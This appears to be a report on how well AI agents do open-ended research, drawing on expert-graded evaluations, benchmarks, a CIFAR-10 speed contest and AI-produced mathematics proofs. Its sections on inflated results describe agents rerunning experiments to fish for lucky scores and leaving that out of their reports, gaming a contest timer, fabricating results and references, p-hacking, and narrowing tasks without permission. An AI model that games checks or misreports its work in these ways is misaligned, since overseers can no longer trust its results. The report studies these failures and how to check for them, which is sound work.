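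METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This suggests that agents have already sped up the scored part of AI development, and it is important evidence that their skills are useful in real AI development and not only in contests. But the estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether the less measurable parts of research have sped up as much.

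None of these studies estimates what share of frontier development consists of raising a known score, and that share could change as models improve. Someone also has to design the tests that produce the scores. In the five-person project, agents could try hundreds of ways to make a model catch more planted mistakes, but only after somebody had built a test where catching planted mistakes was a good sign that the model would notice its own. Once models solve that test, the team needs a harder one, as METR did when its tasks became too easy for models. If agents learned to design good tests, they could turn more of research into work they already do well.

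## Can agents take an open research question to a sound answer?

An agent working on an open-ended research question lacks the feedback it would get in a speedrun, where every training run shows whether it has made progress. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents work without this feedback in two shadow evaluations, in which researchers graded agents' work on the questions from their own unpublished papers.

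### The two questions and the grades

The questions came from two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. Each paper's authors stated their question without hinting at an approach and helped set a budget they considered large enough to answer it.

One paper asked whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other asked for a system that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records, becomes less accurate. These models can lose accuracy without any visible sign when new data differ from the examples they work from. The system also had to stay silent when the data changed without reducing accuracy.

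Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU allowance. It could search the web, pass work to subagents, and get criticism from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. It could also use three outside AI review tools. The investigators intervened three times, without suggesting any research ideas. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

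The authors rejected both papers, using the conference's own scales:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%, but individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of the twelve expected that if the agents failed, it would be because of weak creativity and judgement.

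The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but none did. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The agents ran hundreds of experiments. Their literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

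The agents also made some minor discoveries. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. One agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, and its reviewer considered this finding significant.

### How the agents went wrong

The investigators spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology. They identified five kinds of failure, the first of which was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. For example, the personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. After five hours, a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. It then built its study around five hand-picked traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful". Its reviewer, David Africa,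 noted that the results did not hold up when the agent went on to ten traits.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The warning-system agent put its paper through ten rounds of AI review and got a "weak reject" each time. It mostly narrowed its claims instead of designing a stronger experiment or framing the question differently. Africa saw the same pattern in the other project, where the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

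A closely related problem was the failure to backtrack. The warning-system agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of changing course, it argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the argument a "proof by example", since the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal will fail. In the five-person post-training project, the equivalent mistake would be to try the method on a few dozen hand-written programs, see no gain, and report that models cannot learn to notice their own errors.

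The remaining two failures were more mundane. First, the agents managed their resources badly. One used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in a few hours because they learn from human writing how long research takes. Second, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review.

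The collaborators disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. The task may have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had not found an answer.

To find out whether the problems came from Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, the team repeated the warning-system experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding real data that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

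### What two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time, as the median forecaster expected, would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and one that succeeded 70% of the time would still fail twice in a row 9% of the time. The reviews are more informative than the number of failures alone, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same faults appeared in the pilot runs and in the repeat with Sol. But they cannot show how agents would do across AI research, where many questions are more routine.

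The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This may have influenced them. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave that comment out of a formal review. An outside reviewer would not have had his team's paper in mind.

Many of the criticisms do not depend on the reviewer's preferences, though. Anyone can check Nguyen's finding that one section of the agent's paper described a different detector from the one in its appendix. The agents' own AI reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, also objected to the hand-picked traits and the sweeping conclusion about detectors. In a fairer test, the same experts would grade a mixture of human and AI papers without knowing which were which, but experts who have spent months on a question might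 recognise their colleagues' work.

The investigators also have their own views, and the core team includes the sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan. The investigators disclosed this, invited collaborators with other views, and want people who disagree with them to be involved in future tests from the start.

Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist, an earlier system that writes whole papers, objects that the scaffold gave the agents too few guardrails. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story, he says a more restrictive scaffold would easily have solved some of the problems. This is plausible for the mundane failures, since software can reject a ten-page paper or keep an agent exploring until a set time has passed.

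It is less clear that a scaffold could supply the missing judgement. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold to prevent the failures from recurring. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. A similar combination of OpenClaw and the older Opus 4.6 had already built and released an iPhone app without help, so the scaffold was good enough for a long engineering project.

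### Newer models on scientists' own questions

Kirgis and colleagues planned larger tests with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

The closest substitute is a test in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems from ten scientists who work or used to work at US national laboratories, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. Each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half of the problems had no single number to improve. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

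The agents saw all the conditions in advance, had the original paper with its code and data, and worked without a time limit. They wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done, did not match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

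The agents took about 14 hours per paper on average, although they had no time limit. Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, they seem to have stopped well before they had done all they could.

This test also has weaknesses. The AI judge that graded the papers was GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent with the best integrity record. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same papers, the judge assessed each one four times and had to cite evidence for every verdict. The pass mark was also very strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. A paper with a 90% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria would have only a 4% chance of meeting them all. So although no paper passed, some may have come close, and some published human papers might fail too.

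Results from other tests of newer models are mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents asked to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method invented by humans. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models may therefore be overcoming, at least on paper, the weak study design that was one of the main problems in the shadow evaluations. Those evaluations did not test whether models could choose good questions, because the human authors had already chosen them.

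### Blind peer review as a test

Submitting AI-written papers to a conference avoids the problem of reviewers knowing that an AI wrote them. The best-known attempt used the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, writes and runs code, analyses the results, and writes and reviews its own papers. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. They published the results in Nature in March 2026.

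The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions. If the three manuscripts had been as good as typical ones, about two would have passed, and the chance of at least one passing would have been 97%. Even with only a 30% chance each, at least one would have passed 66% of the time. The result was the first to show that an AI system could write a complete paper that experts found acceptable for a workshop, but it does not show that the system could do so reliably.

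Acceptance at a more selective venue would be stronger evidence, but the NeurIPS experiments with two committees show that any single acceptance is limited evidence. Suppose two committees review the same 1,000 papers and each accepts 250. If they disagree on a quarter of the papers, as the NeurIPS committees roughly did, then 125 of those 250 disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The second committee therefore rejected half of the papers the first accepted, even though the two agreed on three-quarters of all decisions.

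Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If every paper in a batch of 20 had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 88% of the time. The AI Scientist's developers reported all three of their submissions, which makes their result easier to interpret. Another company, Intology, announced in 2025 that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People had helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

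Reviewers at AI conferences rely mainly on the paper itself. NeurIPS asks them to examine the central arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Even a careful reviewer may therefore approve a well-written paper whose numbers do not match the experiments. Checking for a mismatch requires the code and the logs.

### Papers that looked better than the research behind them

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 117 papers written by AI agents. Three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics and chose their own questions. Each paper cost about $9 to produce.

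The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that saw only the manuscripts, gave the Opus 4.6 papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42 on the same scale. Based on these scores alone, an off-the-shelf agent could already write papers as good as an average conference submission.

The tool was poor at distinguishing accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. Human reviewers had rated the accepted papers 1.52 points higher, but the tool rated them only 0.25 points higher. Its written reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so only about 41% of submissions with a favourable review from the tool would be accepted papers.

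Kirgis and colleagues had asked their agents to use the same tool. It recommended accepting early drafts when the other reviewers did not, and both agents gave too much weight to its praise.

When Zhang and colleagues let AI reviewers see the code and logs as well, the scores of all three agents fell. The researchers then inspected every paper themselves and judged that none reached the standard of a leading conference. They found these problems:

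| Problem (share of papers) | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods do not match the code and logs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| References are invented or wrong | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments are too small to support a conclusion | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Agent did not carry out its plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An agent can avoid making things up and still produce weak research. GPT-5.4 planned the fewest experiments and wrote mostly cautious studies, many of which it described as pilots. This kept its reporting fairly honest but left its papers with little evidence. Kimi K2.5 planned more than twice as many experiments and often reported results it had never obtained.

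Google's ScientistTwo has a much better record on accuracy. Nam, Yoon and colleagues report in *ScientistTwo* that they reran its code to confirm the reported numbers, and that none of its 1,814 references was invented. This supports Lu's argument that a stricter system can prevent some of the failures. They also report that it beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, but the problems came with a performance measure, so they were closer to scored tasks than to open-ended questions. The evidence that its papers meet the standard of leading conferences comes from AI reviewers, one of them the same Stanford tool.

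### Trying to match published studies

Another way to judge open-ended work is to compare it with a human study of the same question. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does this with 40 tasks, each based on a published paper, in ten sciences including astronomy, chemistry and neuroscience. The agent receives the question, raw data and related literature, but not the paper itself. An AI judge then compares the agent's report with an expert-written list of the paper's main results. A score of 50 means the agent matched the original study, and a higher score means it did better.

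The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5. It scored 32.3 in physics but only 9.3 in chemistry and 5.5 in neuroscience. The reports looked far better than their contents were, with every agent scoring above 70 out of 100 for professionalism.

Seven of the configurations used GPT-5.4 in different scaffolds, some of them designed specially for research. Their scores ranged from 12.8 to 18.8, so the choice of scaffold mattered, but no scaffold brought GPT-5.4 close to 50.

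In one physics task, agents had to estimate how accurately a quantum computer had run a set of random circuits. The best attempt, by OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, scored 27.45. It correctly found the most obvious pattern in the data, that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper. But the finding was not convincing, because the agent did not check it with a second measure and left out the model that predicts accuracy from the number of operations.

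The scoring rewards agents for doing what the original researchers did, so an agent that reaches a sound conclusion may still lose points for using a different baseline or validation method. The experts in the shadow evaluations could recognise a good alternative, so their low grades are better evidence that the research itself was weak. *ResearchClawBench* partly makes up for this drawback by showing similar problems well outside AI research.

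### Where the lists of failures agree

Agents usually fail because of poor experimental design or weak evidence, and seldom because they cannot run the experiments. In *ResearchClawBench*, most failures came from an unsuitable experimental design, evidence that did not match the original study, or a missing central finding. It was much less common for an agent to produce nothing. Zhang and colleagues judged about half of their 117 papers to have too little experimental evidence, and small or artificial datasets were among the main complaints in both shadow evaluations.

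Agents also tend to narrow the question when they run into trouble. The agents in the shadow evaluations settled for narrower claims, and GPT-5.4 called its studies pilots. Lee and colleagues list cutting back the task without permission as a recurring weakness of newer agents. AI reviewers may encourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers credit for reporting negative results honestly, while human reviewers would not have counted that honesty as a strength.

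In both the July shadow evaluations and the October test by Lee and colleagues, agents reviewed their own work leniently and were reluctant to start again. Agents find faults more easily than they respond to them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a similar result, in which agents were better at catching mistakes than at producing new ideas.

More computing power has not solved these problems so far. When Zhang and colleagues gave the GPT-5.4 agent faster chips, its average score on the topics that needed them fell from 4.51 to 4.26. In *ResearchClawBench*, scores rose only slightly with spending. Extra reasoning did help Opus 4.8 write clearer papers and read the literature more thoroughly, but the model still made the same kinds of mistakes.

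The studies' findings differ most on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to misrepresent results in either paper written by Opus 4.8. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case. In Lee and colleagues' test, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers.

The difference is probably due partly to definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, whereas Lee and colleagues failed any paper whose account did not match its code or records, whatever the reason. The warning-system paper might well have failed that check, because it describes the detector in two conflicting ways. An accidental mismatch can do as much harm as a deliberate one for someone building on the result, because either way the paper does not describe what the agent did.

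## Can agents invent a method and report truthfully what they found?

In the shadow evaluations, experts judged whether agents passed. Epoch AI's InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, October 2026) gave agents a similarly broad project but measured them against a published result. The agents tried to invent a post-training technique as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. Each agent had to find an idea, write the code, run and interpret the experiments, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

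### The method the agents had to match

The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to address a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model gets a single score for each answer, often just pass or fail, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

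With SDPO, the model also gets feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt. Given this feedback, it re-estimates how likely it would be to write each word of its original answer. Training then moves the model towards these revised estimates.

Suppose a model has to write code that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and it ends the list at "n + 1", which in Python includes n. The feedback is to leave n out. Given this feedback, the "+ 1" becomes unlikely while the rest of the line stays likely, so training mainly changes the part that caused the mistake. A single score would have counted equally against every part of the line.

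On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a strong version of the usual method. Each training run took about six hours on four chips.

### What the agents achieved

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip), enough for about 125 runs of the size Hübotter and colleagues used. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method.

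| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score of any agent, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO and gave up; below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO |

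Sol's figure fell from 35% to 15% because its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times. They also excluded gains that the agent had obtained unfairly. If the full gain was 3.6 percentage points, as in Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use tests, Sol's 15% was about half a point. Sol also seems to have copied older methods it already knew.

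Matching SDPO is a demanding standard, because SDPO is a success that eleven researchers thought worth publishing, and many human projects of the same size produce nothing comparable. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count how many matched SDPO. InnovationEval has also used only one human method so far, so it can't show how often agents would succeed with others.

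### Having an idea and making it work

The later runs suggest that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial version of the technique. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Even when Fable 5 was given the paper, it did not match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

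Carrying out an idea takes judgement too. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO trained much more stably after two adjustments, one of which was to make the teacher change more slowly than the student. An agent that implemented only the central idea might get unstable training and wrongly conclude that the idea was bad. To avoid this, it would have to consider that its implementation might be at fault, and test that before rejecting the idea.

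There is also good evidence that newer models can design experiments well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. In eight open-ended research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. At least two human experts attempted each task, and only the best human attempt counted.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat this standard, needing 2.3 times less computing power than the best expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. If the expert took 40 GPU-hours, for example, Opus 5.5 would take about 17. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so its lead could be small.

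The results of the two tests conflict less than they appear to. Sherburn gave each model a fixed problem and at most 40 GPU-hours, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the agents in InnovationEval. The efficiency with which leading models reach a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. InnovationEval allows a much larger budget, so its scores depend mostly on the best result an agent can reach.

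### How repeated runs inflate a result

Owen and Bye could not accept either agent's account of its work without checking it. When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their accounts, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them.

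A simple calculation shows how much an agent can gain this way. Suppose a new method has no effect, and a test covers five datasets, as Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use tests did. The score on each dataset varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent can report its best single run, or it can report the best score for each dataset, even if those scores come from different runs.

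| Number of runs | Average false gain, best single run | Average false gain, best score per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The best of ten results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points on one dataset, that is 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points. Averaging a run's five scores cuts the standard deviation to 2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the best whole run is only 1.4 points too high. If the best of 20 scores were picked separately for each dataset, a useless method would appear to gain more than SDPO's 3.6 points. Those 20 runs would use 480 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of the agents' budget.

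According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents in InnovationEval picked the best result for each dataset, and little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection. The remedy is to train the chosen version several more times and average all the new scores, because the luck that helped it get chosen does not carry over to new runs. Prime Intellect added a similar safeguard to its speedrun by requiring eight runs from fixed starting points.

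People also choose their best results. Hübotter and colleagues chose the best settings for both SDPO and the older method and reported the highest accuracy each reached within a time limit, so luck raised both scores. Rerunning only the new method, by contrast, gives it an advantage over the baseline.

The agents also made their methods sound more original and useful than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had used. GPT-6 Astra did not mention SDPO. Most of these statements were not false, so a reader would need to know the earlier research or test each part of the method separately to see the problem. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the agents' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

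### A real record and a false one

A contest in July 2026 also produced both real progress and inflated results. Researchers asked three models to speed up the training of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The classifier had to reach 94% accuracy on a single chip, and the record time was 1.98 seconds. Each model had five attempts and no internet access.

Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by training first on shrunken pictures, which take less computation, and later on full-size ones. This technique was common in similar contests with larger pictures, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also came up with it but never tried it, and neither beat the record. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 misidentified an existing program as already using it.

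The contest's own timer showed a much larger improvement of 22%, because Fable 5 had also exploited the rules. It moved some of the work to before the timer started. In one attempt it added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool and run slightly faster. It also submitted near-copies of the same program many times to try to get a faster machine, which is another way of choosing the best of many noisy results.

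People had to decide which changes were legitimate, remove the others and time the resulting program over 200 runs. Fable 5's own reports were unreliable. One credited Fable 5 with parts of the program it had started from and gave its starting time as about 12 seconds, although its first scored time was about 2.2 seconds.

The instructions probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Fable 5 often finished its legitimate work and turned to tricks only after the scaffold prompted it to keep improving its score until the budget ran out. A human contestant who had run out of useful ideas could stop. The other two models also tried to game the timer, though less persistently.

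### Why agents sometimes give up flattering claims

Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in the shadow evaluations, where the agents started with more marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. The investigators established this by reading the raw model calls and all the submitted code. Seven of the eleven people they surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or "p-hack", which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant.

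Those agents ran on Opus 4.8, which also tried to game the CIFAR-10 timer, so the difference can't be due only to the choice of model. Unlike the contest, the shadow evaluations didn't reward a better number, and AI reviewers tend to give credit for admitting a negative result, so the agents may have had little to gain from exaggerating. Some collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task, since it let the agents finish without answering the question.

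*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. Good behaviour on one project therefore gives a supervisor little evidence about the next. The paper proposes running the same agent on an analysis repeatedly to measure how it selects results, then correcting the reported statistics for that selection. This would be hard to do with a person, who would remember the earlier attempts.

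Agents can also produce a misleading result without making an obvious mistake. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, each in line with its persona's beliefs. Even so, 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. A company that asks for 20 analyses and reads only the most favourable one could be misled even if every analysis is defensible.

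None of these problems is new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that human researchers have let test data leak into their models in seventeen scientific fields, and have often failed to report how much their results varied between runs. Agents make such selective reporting much easier, because they can repeat an experiment dozens of times without getting tired or needing a colleague's help.

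### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Owen and Bye argue that people would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the value of using agents. How much it reduces that value depends on how long a check takes and how often the work passes. Suppose that a researcher needs w days to do a job alone, d days to explain it to an agent and c days to check each attempt. If each attempt has a chance p of being good enough, and the agent tries again after every failure, the average human time for one usable result is

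d + c/p

Delegating saves time only if this is less than w, or in other words if p is greater than c/(w − d).

For a ten-day job that takes one day to explain and two days to check after each attempt, the agent saves the researcher time only if it succeeds more than 2/9, or about 22%, of the time. At a 50% success rate, the researcher spends five days instead of ten. At 10%, the researcher spends 21 days. The formula holds only if the researcher recognises every bad result and each new attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that keeps failing for the same reason would take up even more of the researcher's time.

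Some checks take computing power rather than skilled people's time. Ten new runs of the size used to test SDPO would need 240 GPU-hours, but a program could launch them and average the scores. Judging whether an idea is original, however, takes someone who knows the field, and checking whether the agent left out unfavourable runs means going through its records. Investigators in the shadow evaluations spent a hundred hours on the logs, but a routine check would probably take less time, because the investigators were also studying how the agents worked.

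Tracing the numbers in a paper is also slow. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numerical claims in papers that agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* test. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for a number would therefore miss most of these errors.

The researchers built an automatic checker that also tests whether a number comes from the right place. It was correct for 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the claims it didn't certify were also sound, so a person still has to check them. If a paper has 100 numbers and each takes 15 minutes to trace, the checker would cut the work from 25 hours to about 19. An AI model given the same evidence approved more of the sound claims than the checker did, but also about three times as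 many of the misattributed ones.

Spot checks can save time. If 20% of a paper's numbers are wrong, checking ten at random will find at least one error 89% of the time. But if only one number in a hundred is wrong, ten checks will miss it 90% of the time, and the wrong number may be the main result. A sensible reviewer would always trace the main result and use random checks to identify careless work.

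Developers can also use software to reject unsupported claims before a person sees them. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verification results only after its developers built compulsory checks into the system. Proof checkers can do much of this checking in mathematics, but no equivalent program can decide whether a new training method is original or will work in larger models.

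As agents become faster, checking could take up more of a team's time. If agents gave the five people in the post-training project 20 candidate methods a week, and each took two days to check, checking them all would take eight people working full time. The five could check only twelve or thirteen, even if they did nothing else. They would need quick automatic tests to reject most of the candidates, or agents that produced fewer and better ones.

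## What mathematics and laboratory science show

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, partly because a program can check a proof written in computer-readable form, whereas a researcher may need days to check whether an agent's new training method works. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. Three results from the following two months have unusually clear records of what the AI did and what people did.

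### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition joins three variables (or their opposites) with "or". With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices, far too many to try one by one. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume ETH.

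On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of the algorithm without human input. It generated 14 million tokens of text, very roughly ten million words. Anthropic does not say how many hours this took or who chose ETH as the target. Its researchers then worked with Claude to present the result more clearly. An OpenAI model independently found a similar algorithm, and both companies produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check.

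People began to study the result within days. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and that OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its own proof.

The discovery changes the theory of computing but not its practice. In OpenAI's version, the number that plays the role of c shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as the puzzle grows. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2^266.

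### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. Random inputs almost never contain such a pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that, if a certain statement about polynomials is true, quantum computers cannot have an exponential advantage on random inputs, at least for yes-or-no questions.

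The statement concerns the influence of a variable, which is how much the value of a polynomial changes when that variable flips between 0 and 1. The change is squared and then averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that a polynomial of this kind always has at least one variable with a fairly large influence, however many variables there are. If they are right, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one by reading the influential variables first.

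Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. PSI then set it to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know how much of the work came from PSI's software and how much from the model.

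Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and wrote a shorter explanation of it for experts. They told PSI that the proof extends several existing lines of work and combines them "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. For example, if an operator rotates ordinary space around a vertical axis, the axis and the horizontal plane through the centre are both invariant subspaces. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace that is closed,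 meaning that it contains all its limit points, and that is neither the zero point nor the whole space.

AI systems cannot replace a team of human researchers. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model built an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. On 5 November, while working on the problem, the model read a construction that OpenAI's AI had produced for an easier version. It kept the general approach but joined the parts of the operator differently, and had its proof on 14 November, after at least nine days of work. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. Anthropic released the five-page paper on 2 December.

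Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, then spent more than an hour reading the proof on video. He accepted it but was wary of relying on the computer verification (Lausson, 2026, *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*).

### What a proof checker contributes

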